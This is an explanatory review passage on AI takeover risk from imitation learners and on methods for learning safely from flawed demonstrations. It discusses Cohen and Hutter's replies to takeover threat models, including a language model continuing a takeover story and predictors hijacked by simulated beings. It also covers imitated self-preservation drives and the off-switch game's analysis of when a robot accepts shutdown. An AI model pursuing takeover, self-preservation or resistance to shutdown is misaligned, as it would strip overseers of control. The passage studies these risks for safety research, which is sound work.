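The subagent and subimitator may also not be separate. Hubinger and colleagues warned against thinking of an inner optimiser as a smaller agent inside the network, since the network as a whole can carry out the optimisation. Cohen and Hutter compare the case of shared parameters to a network that has learned to identify both pictures and musicians. If training continues only on pictures, the network gradually loses its ability to identify musicians. They expect the same to happen to an unused ability to pursue another goal, but say this isn't a "knockdown argument" and depends on the network's design.

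Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, argue more formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors about harm, and that such predictors are rare among those with any given training loss. If $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and training can multiply that fraction by at most $C$, the chance of ending up with one is at most $CR$. For example, if $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. They argue that $R$ and $C$ are both small, but do not support this with measurements of a working system.

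The result also applies to a system designed to avoid imitation. It is trained on data in the form "author A wrote X", and it has to estimate separately whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues chose this design partly because they think training a model to imitate human text "plausibly leads to imitating human drives", such as self-preservation. A system could acquire human drives without causing extinction, so this is consistent with Cohen and Hutter. But it suggests that an imitator might be dangerous even without a hidden, alien goal.

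### Four other arguments

Cohen and Hutter also answer two arguments that they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that even AI systems that only answer questions need goals to decide how to think. Cohen and Hutter extend this to imitators. Good predictions may depend on choosing what to think about, and a process that makes those choices might try to take control of the world to get more computing power.

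They reply that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that the process has no experience of its choices affecting anything outside the calculation. A simple model in which its choices affect only the next prediction can explain all of that experience. A model in which they also affect the Earth needs an extra link from the choices to the Earth, even if the process already has a lot of information about the Earth. This reply is convincing for training on fixed records, but less so once a system can use tools, because the results of its actions then become new inputs, and records of those results could end up in later training data.

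Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that an imitator able to simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must itself be able to do such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter accept this if it means the kind of reasoning humans do, but object to the further claim that this ability would start acting for itself. A simulated plan to manufacture computers might consist of keystrokes that send emails and payments, but no computers get made unless something enters those keystrokes. In the post, as their bibliography quotes it, Yudkowsky claims only that the ability exists. A developer can let the system carry out its plans by giving it control of a real keyboard. Even then, if the imitation is good, the plan is one that a person might have made.

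Paul Christiano's 2016 argument is much stranger, and Cohen and Hutter say he considers it only possibly correct. A predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data will consider worlds containing intelligent beings. Those beings might broadcast sequences of observations in the hope that a predictor somewhere is trying to explain exactly that data. If the predictor gave enough weight to the explanation that its data came from them, they could insert a well-timed "mistake" that gave them influence over our world.

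Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings make the explanation more complicated without making it more accurate. The beings would have to choose our world, and a place in it, from some range of important worlds, and a predictor could draw from the same range without them. If describing the beings takes 30 extra bits, the explanation that includes them starts out about a billion times less probable. The reply holds only if that range has a short description that doesn't mention the beings. If the shortest description were a simulation of the beings working out which worlds matter, the explanation without them would lose its advantage, though Cohen and Hutter consider this implausible.

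The last argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, who considered its events plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In it, a language model concludes that it is a character in a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues that story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model is imitating the human author of the story it is continuing, who doesn't know how to take over the world. That author can describe a successful takeover, but the character's plan wouldn't work if the model's output were connected to the internet.

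### What if someone chooses the prompt deliberately?

Cohen and Hutter accept that a user could set up such a story on purpose, and cite ChaosGPT as an example. Their answer relies on human authors' lack of ability. Their claim that few people would accept extinction doesn't help much, because a user can prompt the system to imitate the few who would.

Suppose one writer in 10,000 would willingly help cause a catastrophe, and a certain prompt is 10,000 times as likely to come before that writer's text as before anyone else's. Given that prompt, a perfect imitator should assign a probability of about one half to the dangerous writer being the one whose text it is continuing, so accurate imitation would itself be dangerous.

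If the imitator really imitated that writer, it would still be limited to what the writer could do. That makes a working plan for world domination unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a convincing fraud, a bomb or a computer virus, because some people know how to make those.

### Harms short of extinction

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only human extinction that follows a takeover. Many people have lied for money, started wars and persecuted minorities, so a system that did any of these things could still imitate people very well. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore gives much less reassurance about such harms.

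Running many copies of an imitator can also make ordinary human behaviour more dangerous. If one person in 1,000 would accept a bribe, about 1,000 out of a million separate officials would accept it. A million copies of one imitator might all accept the same bribe or all refuse it, depending on what the model had learned to do in that situation. If every copy made the same error, the combined effect could be a disaster even if no copy had planned one.

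### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning after it has learned to imitate text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all current leading language models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for moving too far from a purely predictive model, and show that this restraint can fail. They don't claim that such systems are safe, but they consider the risk from long-term planning agents trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible" to be much greater than the risk from imitators.

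The earlier imitation could make the later training more dangerous. If Krueger is right that imitators learn to plan, reinforcement learning only has to redirect an existing planner or remove the limits that came from people. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect reinforcement learning from human feedback to amplify human drives, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. Neither argument establishes how often these effects occur in practice.

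Developers can also reverse the order of training, using reinforcement learning to train an agent and then fine-tuning a second model on its answers. The second model imitates that agent rather than a human, so if the agent is dangerous, a perfect copy would be too. Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators could safely treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents. To apply that rule, a regulator would need to know what produced the demonstrations as well as how the model learned from them.

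## How can a learner use flawed or unsafe demonstrations safely?

A learner can use flawed demonstrations more safely if someone supplies information that the demonstrations lack, such as a ranking of them, examples of what to avoid, the task's reward, or a definition of danger. The methods below differ mainly in which of these they need, and they tend to fail where that information is wrong or incomplete.

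### Rankings and confidence scores

T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, learns a reward $r$ from runs that someone has ranked. For the probability that run $\tau_i$ is better than run $\tau_j$, it uses the same Boltzmann rule as Tien and colleagues,

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\sum_{\tau_i} r(s,a)}}{e^{\sum_{\tau_i} r(s,a)} + e^{\sum_{\tau_j} r(s,a)}}$$

and adjusts $r$ until the higher-ranked runs have higher totals. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.

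A policy learned from ranked demonstrations can outperform all of them, because the learned reward can keep rising beyond the best one. Suppose three drives each pass 100 stop signs, with 10, 30 and 50 full stops respectively, and someone ranks drives with more stops higher. A reward for each full stop at a sign fits this ranking, and a policy that maximises it stops at all 100 signs. But this extrapolation can go too far. If someone ranks drives at 50, 60 and 70 km/h from best to worst, a reward that falls steadily with speed fits the ranking, and a policy that maximises it leaves the car parked.

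D-REX, a successor to T-REX, produces its own rankings. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) point out in *SafeMIL* that this requires running the noisy policies in the environment, which rules out the method when the learner has only recorded data.

D-REX's assumption that adding noise makes driving worse also fails if the demonstrator is bad enough. A clone of the driver who rolls through 90 of every 100 stop signs stops at 10% of them. If coin tosses decide half of its actions, it stops at 30%. D-REX would rank the noisier drives lower and so learn that stopping is bad.

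Confidence-aware imitation gives each demonstration a weight $w_i$ for how far to trust it, and uses the weights in the cloning loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Tesla's grading of clips is a crude form of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. Less extreme weights have surprisingly little effect on a common habit. If each of the driver's 90 rolls gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 stops gets 0.9, the clone still rolls half the time. Reducing that to 5% requires giving each roll less than 1/170 of the weight of a stop.

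### Examples of what to avoid

Bad examples can be easier to collect than rankings, because crashes, red-light violations and user reports of toxic chatbot replies accumulate anyway. A 2016 method called inverse reinforcement learning from failure searches for a reward that makes the learner resemble successful demonstrations and differ from failed ones. This is difficult because a failed run may be mostly fine. For example, a driver who crashes in the last second has usually driven properly until then.

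SafeMIL tries to work out which steps were dangerous when people have labelled only whole runs. It starts with a small set of bad runs, which earn a high reward but break a safety limit, and a larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad runs. The method borrows from multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of examples, called bags, instead of to individual examples. The learner draws a bag $B$ of $K$ runs from each set and scores each bag by its average estimated cost:

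$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat c_\theta$ is a network that gives every step a cost between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability $p$ that the bad bag has the higher score, using the same formula as T-REX.

Steps acquire different costs because the network has to use the same cost function for every run. If $n_{\text{bad}}(x)$ and $n_{\text{mixed}}(x)$ are the average discounted numbers of times that step $x$ occurs per run in the two bags, training pushes its cost up in proportion to

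$$(1-p)\,\big[n_{\text{bad}}(x) - n_{\text{mixed}}(x)\big]$$

A step that is equally common in both bags gets no push. This finds dangerous steps if they distinguish the bad runs, but it also finds anything else that does. Suppose most of the recorded violations happened at night. For drives of 100 steps, ignoring discounting, the counts might be as follows.

| Step | Bad runs | Mixed runs | Push on its cost |
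|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Ordinary driving at night | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| Ordinary driving by day | 38 | 69 | −31 |

Early in training, the learner would raise the cost of night driving 30 times as strongly as the cost of running a red light. This is the same problem as in the brake-light example, but it occurs in a learned cost.

Burnwal and colleagues justify large bags with a proof. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled runs are good, a bag of $K$ contains at least one good run with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha$ at 10%, this probability is 57% for a bag of 8 and 99.9% for a bag of 64. They conclude that, if all bad runs cost about the same, the bad bag has the higher true cost with this probability.

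That proviso has to be very strict. One good run in a bag of 128 lowers the average by less than 1% of the gap between good and bad runs, so ordinary variation among the bad runs could hide the drop. Large bags probably help simply because averages over many runs are more reliable. In one task, safety improved with bag size and then levelled off, while in another, bag size made little difference.

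After learning the costs, SafeMIL clones the unlabelled runs, weighting each by $e^{-\text{cost}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how sharply risky runs are discounted. The experiments use $\beta = 0.5$, which gives a run with an estimated cost of 1 a weight of 0.14 and a run with a cost of 5 almost none.

The tests used 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones in each of six simulated tasks. In three, a robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the others it had to navigate around hazards or boundaries. The table gives the cost of safety violations minus that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. The T-REX variant ranks every unlabelled run above every bad one and uses the learned reward only to weight the cloning loss, so it doesn't test extrapolation.

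| Task | Ordinary cloning | T-REX variant | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst fifth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL was clearly safer under the speed limits and kept most of the reward, but the T-REX variant did much better on Circle. The last column matters more for safety than the averages. On Button, SafeMIL's average cost was below the reference policy's, but its worst runs were far above it. The data also made the task easier than usual, because the good runs came from the quarter with the lowest costs and the bad ones from the quarter with the highest, with nothing in between.

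Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, removed that gap by including runs with every level of cost. OSIL also does more than favour some recorded runs over others. It learns a cost for each step, trains a second function $Q_c$ to predict the total future cost of an action, and then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_c(s_0, \pi(s_0))\big]$$

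The left term is ordinary cloning. The right term penalises the policy for choosing actions with a high predicted cost. Its weight $\alpha$ (no longer the fraction of good runs) rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones.

OSIL beat the best rival on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8, averaged over the same six tasks. On Circle, it still beat its rivals when 20% of the supposedly bad runs were random samples from the mixed set, but its performance fell as that share rose to 50%. Its performance also fell as the number of bad examples dropped from 50 to 5.

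Every method failed in another test, where the bad examples included runs that were unsuccessful but not dangerous. An agent can fail to reach a goal by standing still, circling or heading in almost any wrong direction. A small set of examples can't cover all of these, and including unsuccessful runs left fewer examples of danger.

### Safe demonstrations with unknown limits

Sometimes the demonstrations are safe and the reward is known, but nobody has written down the limits that the demonstrator observed. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers those limits from what the demonstrator could have gained by crossing them. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe one version, in which a function $\phi(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 estimates whether each step is allowed. The maximum-entropy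 probability of a run then gains a factor for each step:

$$P(\tau \mid \phi) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi}\, e^{r(\tau)} \prod_t \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the run's total reward and $Z_\phi$ again normalises the probabilities. Training looks for the $\phi$ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose a delivery robot can earn a reward of 3 by taking the road or 5 by cutting through a playground, and all ten demonstrations take the road. If both routes were allowed, the formula would give the road a probability of 0.12 each time, and the chance of ten in a row would be less than one in a billion. If a rule forbade the playground, all ten demonstrations would be certain to take the road, so they are overwhelming evidence for the rule.

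If the playground route had earned −1 instead, the demonstrator would have taken the road anyway. Ten such trips favour the rule by a factor of only 1.2. The method therefore learns a limit only where crossing it would have increased the reward. If the playground is the quickest route for a later task, the robot may have no rule against taking it. How carefully the demonstrator moves near the playground could provide some of the missing evidence, but this formula doesn't use it.

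Papadopoulos and Vouros also describe two problems with multiplying probabilities over steps. A run of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be allowed, gets a total factor of only 0.37, so the learner can become too cautious about long runs. But a single step with a 50% chance of being forbidden only halves a run's probability, and an extra reward of 0.7 offsets that.

Their own method, SafeQIL, evaluates each step separately, without recovering the limits. The agent receives the task's reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty of $\log\phi(s)$ in unfamiliar ones, where $\phi(s)$ is now the estimated probability that the state comes from the demonstrations. Training also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state above the most similar demonstrated one. The agent can still learn to return to familiar states, because rewards resume there.

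Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 keyboard demonstrations without violations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over possible limits, and an ordinary reinforcement learner with no limits. Each cell shows the average reward, then the cost of violations.

| Task | Person | No limits | VICRL | SafeQIL |
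|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL reduced violations in all four tasks but still committed far more than the person, who committed none. Its reward on Button and Push was negative, which means much of its safety there came from not doing the task. VICRL was the safest method on Circle, but on Goal it committed more violations than the learner with no limits.

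Nearly every method did worse with more demonstrations when Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated the Goal and Push tests with up to 320. By then, SafeQIL's average cost plus one standard deviation on Goal was slightly above that of the learner with no limits. They suspect that the person giving the demonstrations began handling the same situation differently over several days of recording, which left the learner with conflicting examples. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the general difficulty of treating a changing demonstrator as a fixed one.

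### Limits imposed from outside

If someone can define danger in advance, the learner doesn't have to infer it. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, train a policy to imitate people as closely as possible, subject to a condition $d(s_t) \le 0$ at every step, where $d$ might measure how close a car is to a collision. The system works like this:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
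2. The system computes a set of actions that each leave at least one safe continuation, such as an emergency stop, whatever the other drivers do.
3. A final layer of the network, the safety layer, maps the proposal into that set.

The system can't check every steering angle and acceleration, so it checks a sample and uses a bound on how quickly danger can change. Let $w(a)$ be the worst future value of $d$ after action $a$, assuming the best available fallback. If $w(a)$ is negative and changes by at most $L$ per unit of action, then every action within $|w(a)|/L$ of $a$ is also safe. For example, if braking leaves 2 metres to spare and $L$ is 4, all actions within 0.5 units of that braking action are safe.

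This certainty makes the method conservative. The proven value of $L$ can grow as $\beta^T$, where $\beta$ bounds how much one step can magnify a difference between two situations and $T$ is the number of steps ahead. If $\beta$ is 1.1 and $T$ is 50, $L$ is about 117 times as large as for a single step with no magnification, and the region around each checked action shrinks accordingly. A second version of the method avoids this by checking only the corners of a region, but its proof requires linear dynamics.

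Geiger and Straehle proved that if developers train an ordinary imitator and add the safety layer afterwards, the imitation error can grow with the square of the task's length, whereas it grows only linearly if the layer is present during training. The error compounds, as it does in cloning, because a layer that overrides the policy takes the car into situations the policy never learned to handle.

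On recordings of interacting highway drivers, the system matched human behavior almost as well as unconstrained imitators did. It can learn from unsafe drivers as well as safe ones, because the layer blocks dangerous actions wherever they came from. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of how the car and the other drivers can move, and it covers only what $d$ measures.

### Barriers learned from demonstrations

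Engineers also use barrier functions to keep a system safe. A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and in every state some action must lead to a next state $s'$ with

$$h(s') - h(s) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

where $\alpha$ is now an increasing function that is zero at zero. If $\alpha(h) = 0.2h$, for example, $h$ can fall by at most a fifth per step. A robot at $h = 1$ may move to 0.8 but no lower, and one at 0.1 may move only to 0.08, so it slows down as it approaches the boundary and never crosses it. A robot that starts at −1 must get back to at least −0.8.

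Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn $h$ from recordings of the demonstrator's states, without needing the actions. In adversarial imitation, a second network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner tries to make its own look like the demonstrator's. Vishwakarma and colleagues require the second network to score each transition as $D_h = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s))$, and train it to maximise

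$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[D_h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[D_h]$$

with extra terms that push $h$ above zero for the demonstrator's states and below zero for the learner's.

Researchers trained small robot cars in simulation with obstacles in random positions, then tested them on real hardware. GAIL learns a policy directly, while MPAIL plans ahead at each step.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
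|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GAIL with learned barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with learned barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The barrier clearly reduced collisions, and with MPAIL it also helped the car reach the goal. But 20 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. A collision count can also be misleading on its own, because with GAIL and the barrier the car avoided obstacles but almost never reached the goal.

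The method assumes that everything the demonstrator did was safe and everything the learner did was unsafe. The second assumption is false whenever the learner finds its own safe route. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier may wrongly block safe behaviour if the demonstrations cover only a few of the ways to do the task. The learner also kept colliding with obstacles in simulation during training.

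### What the methods guarantee

Most of the proofs concern something other than safety. OSIL's theorem, for instance, limits how much reward the policy can lose compared with the recorded behaviour:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_U, \pi)}$$

Here $J$ is total reward, $\pi_U$ is the policy that produced the data, $\epsilon$ is the most that one action can change the expected future reward, and $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest difference between the two policies in any state. With $\epsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.01$, the possible loss is 20. In practice, OSIL controls the average difference instead of the largest, so even this bound may not hold for the trained policy.

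| Method | Proved | Only measured |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMIL | How often a bad bag costs more than a mixed one, if bad runs cost about the same | Safety of the policy |
| OSIL | Limited loss of reward, if the policy stays close to the data in every state | Safety of the policy |
| SafeQIL | Unfamiliar states are worth no more than nearby demonstrated ones, if the learner knows exactly which states are safe | Safety of the policy |
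| Fail-safe imitation | No violation of the stated condition, if the model is right and a safe action exists at the start | Closeness to human driving |
| Learned barriers | Nothing about the trained barrier, since training only encourages the condition on sampled transitions | Safety and success |

Only fail-safe imitation guarantees safety itself, and it requires the most prior knowledge. SafeQIL's condition doesn't hold in its own experiments, where the learner can only estimate the probability that a state is familiar.

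### Who decides which examples are bad?

The people who supply the bad examples largely decide what the learner treats as dangerous. In OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues warn that their method can therefore encode human bias, and suggest that regulators may need to oversee how developers collect the examples.

OSIL's tolerance of mislabelled runs offers little reassurance about biased labels. Its labelling errors were random, so they only weakened the contrast between the bad runs and the rest, whereas bias creates a false contrast. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's conversations are in a particular dialect and are no more toxic than the others, but users report them so often that they make up 30% of the bad examples. The dialect is then three times as common among the bad examples as in general, so the learner penalises it, just as it did driving at night. Collecting more reports from the same users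 would make the learner more confident in this penalty without correcting it.

Burnwal and colleagues note that the agent may not learn to avoid a kind of behaviour that is missing from the bad examples. If the police record crashes and red-light violations but ignore rolling stops, rolling stops will be about as common in the bad drives as in all the others, and nothing in the data will lead the learner to penalise them. A safety layer that only prevents collisions would also allow rolling stops at every empty junction.

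## Is a learner safer if it stays uncertain about the reward?

A learner that stays uncertain about the reward can avoid plans that would be disastrous if one of its less likely guesses were right. It can also have a reason to let a person stop it. Both protections fail if the learner has ruled out the person's true reward.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and many IRL methods simply choose one of them. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, gives every candidate reward a probability instead. After seeing demonstrations $D$, the learner's posterior is

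$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}$$

where $P(R)$ is the prior, the probability of reward $R$ before any demonstrations, and $Q_R(s,a)$ is the value under $R$ of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally. The fraction is the Boltzmann rule again, so a reward gains probability if the recorded actions were good ones by its standard.

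There are usually too many possible rewards to check them all, so the algorithm samples them. It changes the reward weights slightly, solves the task again, compares how well the old and new weights explain the demonstrations, and keeps or rejects the change. Over time it visits each reward about in proportion to its posterior probability. This is slow on large tasks because every step requires solving a planning problem.

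Suppose a delivery robot starts with three equally probable guesses about what its owner wants. The demonstrations are six times as probable under the first guess as under the third, and three times as probable under the second as under the third, so the posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The robot can cross the lawn (plan A) or go round it (plan B).

| What the owner cares about | Probability | Return of plan A | Return of plan B |
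|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.6 | 10 | 3 |
| Speed and quiet | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Not damaging the lawn | 0.1 | −50 | 3 |
| Mean | | 4 | 3 |
| Average of the worst 10% | | −50 | 3 |

A planner that uses only the most probable reward chooses A by 10 to 3. One that uses the mean still chooses A, but only by 4 to 3. One that uses the worst 10% of cases chooses B. Keeping a posterior therefore doesn't make a learner cautious unless it also plans for the bad cases.

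### How much could a learned policy lose?

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the posterior over rewards to estimate how badly a policy might do. They computed the policy's regret under each sampled reward, sorted these regrets from smallest to largest, and reported one near the high end. With 1,000 samples, for example, the 950th smallest regret estimates the level that the policy's regret stays below with 95% probability. To be 95% confident of that level despite sampling error, their formula uses the 961st instead.

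They tested the bound on 200 random 9 by 9 grids with unknown terrain costs. It averaged 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. An earlier guarantee gave 142.59 and 47.53 for the same numbers of demonstrations and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. No policy in these grids can lose more than 20, so both values were too large to be useful.

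A second test was to identify the safest of three driving policies from a single demonstration, which lasted 100 steps and had no collisions. The table compares the new bound with a worst-case bound based on feature counts, the quantities that Abbeel and Ng's method matches.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Bound from feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right and avoids cars | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
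| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

Feature counts rank the safe policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so a car that kept to the right had very different feature counts from the demonstration, and collisions were too rare to outweigh that difference. The posterior ranked all three policies correctly because it was also based on what the driver did when another car was in the way.

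The bound's reliability depends on how accurately the learner estimates the demonstrator's rationality. When Brown and Niekum made 20% of the demonstrator's actions random but set $\beta$ to 50, which treats the demonstrator as nearly perfect, the bound often fell below the true loss. Values of $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10 worked well, but the learner has no simple way to find the right value from a few demonstrations.

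A percentile bound can also miss a disaster that falls just beyond the chosen percentile. In the lawn example, plan A has no regret with 90% probability, so its 90% bound on regret is zero, but its 95% bound is 53.

### Balancing the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoided this problem by averaging over the whole bad tail. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

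$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

Here $\psi(\pi,R)$ measures how well policy $\pi$ does under reward $R$. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the policy's average performance over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior. The user chooses $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, plan A scores $4\lambda - 50(1-\lambda)$ and plan B always scores 3, so the robot crosses the lawn only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.98.

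For small tasks with known dynamics, a linear programme can find this policy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Leaving a machine alone was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially in the last of four stages of ageing. The policy based only on average cost never replaced any parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before it.

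In another experiment, a demonstrator avoided red squares on a grid, which suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much. The policy optimized for the average reward took a shortcut through red. The cautious policy's route depended on how Brown and colleagues defined a bad outcome. If it meant doing worse than the demonstrator, the policy avoided red completely. If it meant a low total return, the policy cut through one red square, because white squares might be penalized too and the detour crossed many of them.

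Both versions did better than maximum-entropy IRL and an older worst-case method. However, the researchers scored every policy against the learner's own posterior, so the test shows that BROIL optimises its intended objective, but not whether the posterior was right. They say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, and that too much caution can also be a problem, as with a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

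### Inverse reward design: treating a stated reward as evidence

People sometimes write a reward down instead of demonstrating the task, and they leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward only on dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives into it.

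Their proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote and $w^*$ those she intended, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\,\tilde\phi}$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each feature a robot following $\tilde w$ would encounter in training. There was no lava in training, so its entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. The intended weight on lava could be −100, 0 or 100 without changing the probability of what Alice wrote. Her written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about it stay where they started.

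If those three weights are equally probable, their average is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward will still cross the lava to save a few steps. It avoids the lava only if it also plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists ways to do this, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole path.

The calculation is hard to do exactly because it compares the reward Alice wrote with every other reward she might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by having the robot work out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treat that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and run ordinary IRL on them.

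In simulation, the robot avoided lava even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. A robot that followed the written reward literally went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot chose a target that both identified.

This protection covers only what was missing from training. If Alice's reward led to bad behaviour in training that she failed to notice, the robot would take that behaviour as evidence of what she wanted. It would also be as suspicious of a harmless new surface, such as a red carpet, as it is of lava.

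### Learning as a game between a person and a robot

In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the person and the robot as two players with the same reward, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards. Both players gain when the robot learns the reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. Apprenticeship learning is one kind of game in this framework.

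Teaching matters because efficient behaviour can be ambiguous. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that someone likes only coffee or likes coffee and tea equally, and then sees the person take coffee. A perfectly rational person who likes only coffee would always do this, and one who likes both would do it half the time, so the probability the robot assigns to "only coffee" rises to just two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that any action that is optimal for both goals limits the robot's confidence in this way, even if the person is perfectly rational. A person trying to teach the robot could push the tea away first, which takes a moment longer but shows that they like only coffee.

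### When does a robot have a reason to let itself be switched off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces shutdown to one decision. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. If the robot ends up off, the outcome has a value of 0.

Let the action be plan A, crossing the lawn. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. A person who knows what they want will allow the plan if it is worth 10 and stop it if it is worth −50, so waiting is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

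$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $U$ is the value of the action to the person and $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it. Here $\Delta$ is 9 − 4 = 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and is positive if the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad. This holds even if the robot is fairly confident, because a correct decision to stop it can only help. If the switch worked at random, rather than through a decision that depends on $U$, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it enabled.

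People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. If $p$ is the robot's probability that the plan is harmful, and the plan is worth acting on immediately, the robot waits only if

$$e < \frac{50p}{50p + 10(1-p)}$$

| Robot's probability that plan A is harmful | Value of acting immediately | Robot waits if the person errs less often than |
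|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 0.5% |
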